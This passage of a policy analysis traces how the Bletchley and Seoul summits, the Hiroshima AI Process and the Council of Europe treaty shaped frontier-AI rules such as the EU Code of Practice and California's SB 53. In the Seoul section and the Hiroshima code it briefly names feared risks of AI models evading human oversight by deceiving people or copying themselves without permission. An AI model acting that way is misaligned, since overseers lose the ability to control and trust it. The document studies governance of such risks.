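The most durable product of the Bletchley summit was a report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain's science ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a group of academics in summarising what researchers knew. Participating countries sent representatives to an advisory panel. The group published an interim version in May 2024. At the Seoul summit that month, governments agreed to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). The first full edition, renamed the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Its authors assess evidence and do not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

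The report had a traceable effect on the EU's Code of Practice, which experts took through three drafts before the final text. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the considerations they used to decide which risks counted as systemic. One was whether major international documents already recognised the risk, and the draft gives four examples: the Hiroshima code, the interim version of Bengio's report, a report by a United Nations advisory body and a paper from the OECD. The draft lists five systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination and loss of human oversight.

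The final version dropped discrimination from the mandatory list. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the remaining four as risks that a company cannot negotiate away. Three of them (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) also appear in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The scientific report may have helped make these three the common core, but Biden's executive order had singled them out before the scientists began work.

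Some of the same people worked on both texts. Bengio chaired the Code's working group on technical safeguards while leading the report, and two of the Code's vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera and Rishi Bommasani, had helped write the report's interim version. Britain had brought these researchers together, but they worked as independent academics, and the EU's AI Office chose them for their expertise.

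By the five tests for a broker, Bletchley succeeded at convening but achieved very little brokerage. Britain had access to both sides, but it is hard to find a gap for it to fill, because American and European ministers were still meeting in the Trade and Technology Council. A phrase, probably a definition, and a scientific summary that the drafters in Brussels used did pass between the two sides, but these count as convergence in vocabulary. The testing promises might have counted as a change in practice if the companies had kept them promptly. The White House had already chosen its approach in July.

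### The Seoul summit

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. By coincidence, the Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval on the opening day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts that governments agreed at the summit.

Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had discussed testing at Bletchley, signed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation between their safety institutes. The agenda now covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety, and the leaders called the three "interrelated goals". They also recognised the importance of interoperability between governance frameworks, meaning that different national rules should work together. This addresses the differences between US and EU rules more directly than anything in the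 Bletchley Declaration, but the leaders did not say which rules should be made compatible or how.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement the next day. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this time, while Mexico and New Zealand did. The ministers were more specific than the leaders about the risks, naming models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

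The Seoul summit is remembered mainly for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a document that no government signed. Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to it, and AGORA preserves the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The leaders' declaration only "notes" the commitments, a verb that diplomats use to acknowledge a text without endorsing it.

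Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to explain in it how it would do the following:

- assess the risks of its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
- keep risks below those thresholds, and monitor how close its models come to them;
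- respond if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or releasing it at all.

Companies also agreed to share with "trusted actors" details that were too sensitive to publish. The only governments the text names as trusted actors are the companies' home governments. For most signatories that meant the US government, so the commitments gave the EU no particular right to see these details.

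The opening paragraphs also list eight good practices. These repeat the eight White House commitments of July 2023 in the same order and largely in the same words, including the protection of "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The commitments, which seven American companies had negotiated with the Biden administration, now also had French, Korean, Emirati and Chinese signatories.

### How many companies published a framework

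A month after the deadline, twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM only summarised how it already governed AI, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework about AI that runs on its devices. Excluding these eight leaves 12 of the 20 signatories, and 10 of the original 16. The eight include all three Chinese signatories and Mistral AI, the only signatory based in the EU.

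Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies before the Seoul summit, so the other nine companies are better evidence of what it achieved. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, shortly before or during the Paris summit, though xAI's was a draft. Four companies acting independently would be unlikely to choose the same two weeks. The EU's AI Act does not explain the timing either, because its duties for these models did not apply until August. Most likely, the companies published then because they had promised two governments a document by the Paris summit.

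A published framework can still be weak, and under the Seoul text a company can rewrite its framework as long as it explains the change publicly. METR's archive holds nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

### The commitments beside the EU Code and SB 53

The EU published its Code of Practice and California passed SB 53 within sixteen months of the Seoul summit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that applies to models with systemic risk. The table compares the three texts where they overlap most.

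| | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code, safety chapter (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish by the Paris summit | Give the full text to the AI Office; publish a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Publish, and review every year |
| Risk thresholds | Company decides when a severe risk becomes "intolerable" and explains why | Company defines measurable risk tiers, based on capabilities, and justifies them | Company defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
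| Testing | Internal and external; outside results count "as appropriate" | Full assessment before release, lighter tests during development, outside evaluators in most cases | Assess catastrophic risk before release, publish a summary and disclose the role of outside evaluators |
| Incident reporting | None | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | To the state within 15 days; to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

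The three texts are most similar on the framework and the thresholds. Each requires a company to write down in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what it would do about them, and each lets the company set its own thresholds. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to define common thresholds, but neither the EU nor California has set any.

California mainly requires a large developer to publish its framework and then follow it. The European version requires much more. A company has to estimate when its models will reach the next risk tier, confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and keep up with the state of the art. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that setting measurable tiers in advance stops companies from deciding what is acceptable around the time of release, when they have most reason to be lenient.

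The three agree that testing should happen before release but differ on who should do it. Incident reporting does not come from the Seoul commitments, under which companies should encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities but do not have to tell a government when something has gone wrong.

The two sets of requirements overlap enough for a company to write one framework for both markets. In November 2025, METR (2025) published an illustrative framework that marks the passages derived from SB 53 and relates others to particular measures in the EU Code.

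### Where the drafters got their text

Drafters in Brussels and Sacramento may have based their laws on the Seoul commitments, or they may have worked directly from the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. Britain and South Korea would count as brokers only if the drafters relied on the Seoul commitments.

The drafts of the EU Code acknowledge their sources in general terms. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) says that it takes international approaches into account, as the AI Act required, and it already contains a measure on a "Safety and Security Framework". The second draft adds "industry best practice" to the acknowledged influences, and the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) keeps it. None of these acknowledgements mentions Seoul. The second draft gives four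 international documents as examples, but the Seoul commitments are not among them, and the recitals of the final chapter cite no summit.

The second draft of the Code combined the same three elements as the Seoul commitments: each company had to name a level at which a risk would be "unacceptable" (intolerable, in the Seoul text), potentially in the absence of mitigation, and justify how it chose that level. Another parallel remains in the final chapter. At Seoul, companies promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks. Under the Code, a framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model. This requirement is unusual, which makes direct borrowing plausible.

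The Code's procedures look like the companies' own. Signatories run tests at set points during development, which may depend on elapsed time or on the computing power used in training. The Seoul text has nothing so specific, but Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months. Anthropic and OpenAI also sorted risks into ascending levels with safeguards for each, much as the Code does with its tiers.

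Other sources support this reading. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a study published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, matches safety measures in the Code's third draft with related passages from more than a dozen companies' existing documents. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk treats the Code's frameworks as another name for policies companies already had.

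The two routes are hard to separate because the Seoul commitments are a shorter, more general version of the company policies. The drafters in Brussels probably took the detail from the companies and some of the framing from Seoul.

The case that Seoul influenced California is weaker. In February 2024, three months before the summit, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, later vetoed by Newsom, that already required a written safety protocol and incident reports. In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators wrote that the major developers had voluntarily begun publishing frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently, so they made the practice compulsory.

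The EU is another possible influence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. Bommasani, the vice-chair in Brussels, was also a lead writer of the expert report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto.

### How far Seoul counts as brokerage

Seoul does better than Bletchley on the five tests, mainly because companies acted afterwards. It supplied a missing text more than it resolved a disagreement. In May 2024 the EU had a law requiring developers to assess and reduce systemic risks without specifying how, and the United States had an executive order requiring them to report test results. Neither required companies to publish their own limits. The hosts had access to both governments, but the result came from their access to the companies.

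The White House list and the idea of a safety framework both began in the United States, and both appear in the Seoul commitments that Britain and South Korea presented. Both ideas reached companies outside the United States and, in part, the drafters in Brussels. Several of the largest developers also published safety frameworks to meet a deadline that only the Seoul commitments had set.

The claim is weaker for law. Without the Seoul summit, the EU Code would probably still have required a framework, because three of the leading developers already had one and the AI Act needed a way to turn general duties into procedures. But the drafters would have had fewer examples to work from, since nine of the twelve companies with a framework in March 2025 had published it after Seoul. California's legislature was already working on the question.

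The Seoul summit therefore brokered some convergence in company practice and contributed modestly to convergence in European law. Most of the influence ran from American companies to everyone else. It is difficult to divide credit between the hosts. Britain had asked for safety policies before Bletchley and had written the guide to them, so the substance looks largely British. South Korea provided the occasion, brought in two of its own companies and offered a broader agenda that kept governments with little interest in frontier risk involved.

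## Japan: the Hiroshima AI Process

Japan held the presidency of the G7 in 2023. On 19 May, at their summit in Hiroshima, the group's leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process to work out common safeguards for advanced AI, especially generative systems such as ChatGPT. This was more than five months before Britain's Bletchley summit. Japan also had an easier start than Britain, because the United States was already a G7 member and the EU took part in its meetings, while China was not involved.

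*The Gender Code* (2025) lists four strands of work: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, and joint projects. The code of conduct matters most here because it covers much the same companies as the EU's rules for GPAI models and California's SB 53.

### From a transatlantic plan to a G7 code

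On 31 May 2023, twelve days after the process began, the EU and the United States announced plans for a voluntary AI code of their own. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, presented them at the end of a Trade and Technology Council meeting. According to Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct*, the code would set non-binding standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency. The two sides would put it to the G7 leaders as a joint proposal and encourage companies to sign. Vestager wanted to move quickly because the AI Act was still some way from taking effect, and The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) quotes her promising a draft "within the next weeks".

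Washington and Brussels had therefore decided, without a go-between, to agree a voluntary code through the G7. Japan's process gave them a forum for doing so. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* dates the Commission's work on the G7 code to Vestager's announcement.

Much of the wording came from the White House. In July seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House, which Britain and South Korea reused at Seoul a year later. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists twenty governments the administration had consulted, including Japan's, and expresses hope that the commitments will "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process. On 7 September the G7's digital ministers agreed to develop guiding principles for developers. *The Foundation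 Model Transparency Index* (2023) quotes one proposed principle, that companies should "publicly report models' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The companies had made the same promise in July, with "areas" in place of "domains".

The leaders welcomed the finished code and eleven guiding principles for the same developers in a G7 (2023) statement on 30 October, the day President Biden signed his executive order. The table lists the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* beside the July commitments.

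| Action in the Hiroshima code | Closest White House commitment |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks across the life cycle | Test systems internally and externally before release |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities |
| 3. Publish capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | The same |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Share information on managing risks |
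| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | None |
| 6. Invest in security, including for model weights | Protect unreleased model weights |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | The same |
| 8. Prioritise research on reducing risks | Prioritise research on societal risks |
| 9. Develop AI for the world's greatest challenges | The same |
| 10. Develop and adopt international technical standards | None |
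| 11. Manage data quality; protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

Eight of the eleven actions have an American counterpart, though the G7 broadened several of them. For instance, it extended testing before release to cover a system's whole life, and added incident reporting to information sharing. The other three actions are harder to trace. Protecting personal data and copyright is a European priority, but the leaders had already put copyright on the agenda at Hiroshima, so the idea could have come from Japan or any other member.

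### What developers should do under the code

Under the first and most detailed action, developers should test their systems at several points, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should look for risks such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, control of critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. For each significant release, they should publish a report on their safety evaluations, the system's limits and the results of attempts to make it misbehave.

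These are recommendations, and many carry the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible". The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems" but gives no computing threshold or other test for identifying them. Developers should "work towards" reporting incidents, but the code sets no deadline, while the EU's Code of Practice and California's law both do.

Washington and Brussels could both accept such a text because neither had to change its plans. The code is voluntary guidance, and it allows jurisdictions to "take their own unique approaches" to carrying it out. Companies are meant to follow its actions while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. For the Biden administration, which had no AI statute and little prospect of one, this meant that other governments were endorsing promises American companies had already made. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code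 of Conduct*, from Inflection AI, one of those companies, praises the code for building on the July commitments and making them operate globally.

The European Commission interpreted the same text differently. It said that the code would "complement" the binding rules that EU legislators were then finalising, so European officials could treat it as a temporary measure within the EU and a way to promote the EU's approach elsewhere. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the code reflected EU values, and its opening paragraphs commit developers to human rights, non-discrimination and the rule of law. They also describe systems that undermine democratic values as "not acceptable". This resembles the AI Act's bans, but the G7 did not name any banned practices.

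### How the reporting framework works

The G7 had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether companies followed it. Italy, which took over the presidency in 2024, asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to design a framework for this. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) traces the request to a ministerial declaration in Trento that March. After a pilot with companies, the G7 finalised the framework in December, and the OECD launched it on 7 February 2025.

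Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses advanced AI may report by sending the OECD a completed questionnaire built around the code's eleven actions. The first version covered risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human and global interests, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Organisations may choose how much to disclose, and the OECD encourages them to update their answers every year.

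The OECD then publishes the answers in full on its website without reviewing or verifying them. Its analysts use the full set of answers to describe general practice, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether a particular company's answers are true or good enough. The OECD's terms mention no grade, follow-up question or penalty. A reporting organisation may appear under the Hiroshima brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. A poor answer has no formal consequence, though it can embarrass a company if a journalist, customer or researcher notices it.

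Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, at an event alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. The OECD (2026) simplified the form, mainly to help small firms, and gave model developers, application developers and deployers separate questions. It also added questions on AI agents.

### Who reports, and how well

The OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations, in April 2025. Its website had 25 reports by the end of that year, the same number that its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives for the first round. The second round opened with 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and had 35 by 19 November. The OECD's list gives the following breakdown by home country.

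| Home of the organisation | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| EU member states | 4 | 13 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Most of the growth came from France, where organizations submitted no reports in the first round and ten in the second, after the relaunch in Paris. Few of the French newcomers build frontier models. The newcomers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. A preparatory school in South Korea has reported in both rounds.

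Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have also reported twice, so the framework reaches several of the companies that matter most to American and European regulators. The list does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version when it came out. Amazon and Mistral AI were among them, but neither had a 2026 report on the site by 19 November.

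The OECD's own assessment of the first round was favourable. The OECD (2025) said in a press release that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and were finding and reducing risks in increasingly sophisticated ways. The underlying analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, drew on 20 organisations' descriptions of their own work, so it cannot confirm that they do what they reported.

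Outside reviewers were more critical. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the measures that large companies report taking against AI risks, cites a review by Bogen and colleagues that found the first reports high-level, inconsistent in scope, and difficult to compare or verify. The difficulty of comparison is a serious fault because the framework is meant to make companies comparable. *Unmitigated?* describes version 2.0 as an improvement because it replaces open-ended questions with structured ones and asks about systemic risks with indicative thresholds. The study also warns that a company could describe its risk management process without naming any of the risks it faces.

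### The Friends Group

The Friends Group is the most clearly Japanese part of the process. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it at an OECD meeting in Paris on 2 May 2024 as a voluntary group of governments that support the spirit of the Hiroshima Process. It began with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources). Kenya, Nigeria, Cambodia and Vietnam joined later that year. By August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the EU, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report based on ministry figures. A parallel community of companies and international organisations had 52 partners in October.

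Members are not obliged to adopt the code. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an action plan in March that consists mostly of workshops, training courses and shared case studies. It also includes a study of how the Hiroshima texts fit with other governance frameworks, led by Japan's communications ministry, a Singaporean agency and the South Korean school. The study's planned comparisons include one with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The plan does not include a comparison of EU and American rules.

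The group has given Japan a large diplomatic following, especially among countries outside the G7. It has spread a text that the United States and the European Union had already accepted, which is different from bringing the two closer together.

### Whether a Hiroshima report counts as compliance

European drafters drew on the Hiroshima code when they identified risks for Recital 110 of the AI Act and the second draft of the Code of Practice. Neither text allowed companies to use the Hiroshima code to prove that they comply.

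The OECD tells organisations that taking part in the Hiroshima framework "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A developer may reuse sentences from its Hiroshima report when reporting to the EU's AI Office, but it still has to supply everything the office requires.

The clearest American reference to the process is in the White House announcement of July 2023, which came out before the code existed and only expressed support for the process. Answering an OECD questionnaire does not replace the safety framework and incident reports that California requires. Anthropic connects the two. In its entry in the Friends Group's action plan, the company says that it publishes its safety policy and uses the Hiroshima framework to report on how it carries out that policy. Anthropic had already written the policy, so the Hiroshima report is a further use of it.

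### Is the code too general to matter?

Critics can fairly object that the code is not binding. Governments as far apart as Washington and Brussels agreed to it because it left every difficult choice open, including which models it covers, how much risk is too much and who checks compliance. A company can endorse all eleven actions without changing what it does. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness across the middle powers' domestic rules, which they say "converge on form, but diverge on force".

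Supporters can reply that a common form is useful even before it is binding. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento need many of the same facts: which tests a developer ran, what it found and how it protects its models. If companies routinely record these facts under agreed headings, governments that later want to align their rules can start from the existing answers instead of negotiating a new form. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner, Hodes, who calls this "convergence through practice" and expects voluntary commitments to become shared assessments, standards and market expectations that work much like regulation.

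The saving may be small, however. Schwab and colleagues also cite Christoph, who argues that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, at little cost. If so, separate forms are only a minor burden for developers, and a common form gives governments little reason to change their laws. The first round of reports also weakens the reply, because reviewers could not compare the answers even though the form was common. Version 2.0 will be a better test. The supporters' case would be much stronger if the AI Office or an American state agreed to accept even one section of a Hiroshima report in place of its own paperwork.

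### What Japan added

Japan does well on access, the second of the five tests for a broker. It chaired the group in which American and European officials negotiated the text, and both sides treated the process as a joint effort. Japan does less well on the first test, which is whether there is a real gap between the two sides. In 2023 the United States and the European Union were already planning a code together and could talk directly at any G7 meeting.

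Dated documents show that American wording passed from the July commitments into the ministers' statement in September and the code in October, and that the code's list of risks later passed into a recital of the AI Act. But the United States and the EU both took part in the negotiations, so neither needed Japan to carry a proposal to the other. Japan contributed as chair by setting the agenda, keeping to a timetable and finding language that everyone could sign.

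The changes that followed the Hiroshima AI Process are modest. Some large developers now publicly answer a common set of questions, a small convergence in company practice, and the United States and the European Union share a vocabulary for describing risks. The process has not changed any binding duty in either regime. Given the Trade and Technology Council's plan, a voluntary transatlantic code would probably have appeared in some form without Japan's initiative, and Italy and the OECD deserve much of the credit for the reporting framework.

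Japan's strongest claim to being a broker rests on what it did after its G7 presidency ended. For three years it kept the process staffed and recruited new members, a role that Cooper, Higgott and Nossal called "manager" in their work on middle powers. This work became more useful once the Trade and Technology Council stopped meeting. In May 2026, with the Trump administration taking part, the G7 digital ministers commended the revised reporting framework as a platform for "coherence" in how companies assess and report AI risks. In October the French chair listed the framework among the existing efforts that the group could use to coordinate on frontier models.

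春夏冬 points out that this suits Japan, which can offer a framework it already helps to run instead of competing to lead a new body. The arrangement also depends on whoever holds the presidency, which will be the United States in 2027.

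## The Council of Europe treaty on AI: a compromise over private companies

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that legally binds the states that ratify it, unlike the voluntary declarations and codes agreed at Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul. The United States and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, after a long argument over whether it should cover private companies.

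### An organisation larger than the EU

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is separate from the EU. Its 46 members include all 27 EU states, along with Britain, Switzerland, Norway, Turkey and others. Unlike the EU, which can pass laws that apply directly to companies, the Council of Europe can only offer treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights. Countries outside Europe can join some of the others, including the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

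In 2022 the member governments set up a committee, chaired by Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, to negotiate a treaty on AI. Each member state had a vote, and the European Commission negotiated for the EU's members. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven non-member states that took part as observers: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. They could speak and propose text but not vote.

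*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based partly on interviews, reports that European Commission officials held up the treaty talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. The EU was still writing its AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. Serious bargaining began in the spring of 2023.

### Opt in or opt out

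Schneider's first draft, of June 2022, applied to both public and private actors. It also gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and human review. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan called the draft's scope "unclear and too broad" and listed 16 provisions it considered too ambitious. Switzerland wanted the treaty to distinguish between the responsibilities of governments and companies. The compilation has no comments from the United States or Canada.

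The American position became public through a leak. EURACTIV's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) quoted a US proposal under which the treaty would cover only AI systems used by a state or on its behalf. A government could extend the treaty to its private companies by making a declaration, which negotiators called opting in. The Commission preferred an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them. The Commission also proposed a time limit on such exemptions, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2024), but the final text does not include it.

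Hoxtell reports that the American negotiators said from the beginning that they could not accept binding rules for the private sector. One reason was that Congress had passed no general AI law, so President Biden could give orders to federal agencies and their contractors but had little power over other companies. An opt-in would also spare the Americans the embarrassment of publicly exempting their companies from a human rights treaty.

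The text moved towards the American position in July 2023. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares the published drafts and finds that the July version no longer regulated private actors directly and dropped most of the specific individual rights. The question was still open in December, when the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three options for the scope:

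- Option A covered all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried them out.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and asked states to take "appropriate steps" regarding private entities.
- Option C covered everyone in principle, but let states address the risks from private entities "progressively".

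A meeting in late January 2024 ended in stalemate. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. When the final round opened in March, Canada, Japan and Britain still supported the United States, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

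The Commission had less to lose from a concession than its public stance suggested, because companies selling in the EU would have to follow the AI Act regardless of the treaty. Several EU governments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, also cared more about attracting many signatories than about a strict text.

### What each party can choose

The final scope article, Article 3, combines parts of the December options. The version that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted in May requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, much as in Option B. For other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. That phrase comes from Option C, without the word "progressively".

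When it signs or ratifies the treaty, each party must declare how it will deal with the private sector. It can either apply the treaty's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

The two routes can have very different results. Suppose a company uses AI to choose between job applicants. If its government has taken the first route, the treaty's rules on transparency, risk assessment and remedies apply. If the system significantly affects human rights, the government must give rejected applicants a way to complain and to get enough information to contest the decision. Under the second route, the government must still address the risk, but the explanatory report says that this does not necessarily require new legislation and that voluntary measures can be enough. If the company is choosing staff for a government ministry, the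 main chapters apply under either route.

Hoxtell says that the opt-in prevailed, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* describes this arrangement as an opt-out. Neither label fits exactly, because a party may not ignore the private sector altogether but may rely on voluntary commitments from companies. According to the explanatory report, the drafters expect parties that rely on such commitments to change their approaches as they develop their own regulation, but the treaty sets no deadline for this.

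Another clause, which particularly suits the United States, lets federal countries reserve the right to accept obligations only in line with their own division of powers. The treaty would still bind the US federal government, but on matters that belong to the states, that government would only have to inform them of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act.

### The exemption for national security

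The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security but gave way to European opposition. American officials argued that a treaty covering security agencies would keep out governments that abuse human rights, including China's, because they would not accept such duties. EU member states had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

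Under Article 3, a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" it respects international law and democratic institutions. The wording became looser in the last months of the talks. Three of the four versions in the December draft covered only "essential" security interests and allowed the exemption only if the activities complied with international law. The final text dropped the word "essential" and replaced the condition with an "understanding".

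According to the explanatory report, the exemption covers ordinary police work only when national security is at stake, and it does not cover a dual-use system when a government uses it for other purposes. National defence is entirely outside the treaty, as it is outside the Council of Europe's work in general. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* cites Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who noted that the treaty would not affect Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

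### Signed by 21, ratified by one

Twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty by 23 October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

| Signatories | Signed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 | Signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | Albania, Armenia, North Macedonia |
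| Non-members | Israel, United States | Canada, Japan, Uruguay | |
| European Union | Signed for its 27 member states | | |

As of late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the treaty. It did so on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, which CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* describes. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect about three months after the fifth, so it cannot enter into force before February 2027.

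The United States has neither ratified the treaty nor withdrawn its signature. Hoxtell considers ratification "highly unlikely" under President Trump.

Three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's main chapters to them, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine has instead chosen "other appropriate measures", an option that exists largely because of American pressure. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have until ratification to decide.

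Participation has been uneven across regions. Schwab and colleagues point out that five of the eleven non-member negotiators were Latin American and none were African. Of those five, only Uruguay has signed. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee in 2025, after the text was final. China, India, South Korea and Singapore did not take part, although South Korea and Singapore are two of the middle powers most active elsewhere in AI diplomacy. States that stayed out of the negotiations can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if every party agrees.

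### Did the compromise empty the treaty?

Campaigners argued that most of the risks to human rights come from how companies design and use AI, so a treaty that lets governments leave companies to voluntary measures fails to bind those responsible for most of the risk. One group, AlgorithmWatch, warned that excluding companies would "send a dangerous signal". Reiners thought the opt-in design made the treaty not especially binding. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, had asked for a treaty "addressed to all stakeholders". It welcomed the final draft but noted that it covered public and private actors unequally. The Assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratify it, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

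The companies' behaviour supports the critics. Hoxtell found that industry representatives realised early that the treaty would create no direct duties for them. Far fewer attended the committee's meetings after the July 2023 draft came out.

Defenders reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. The Loop argues that without the flexible clause, the United States might have left the talks. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes this as a familiar trade-off in human rights treaties, where stricter terms tend to discourage states from ratifying. Hoxtell adds that the Budapest Convention has remained relevant for decades because it rests on general principles, and that an AI treaty could likewise start with broad duties and add more detailed ones later.

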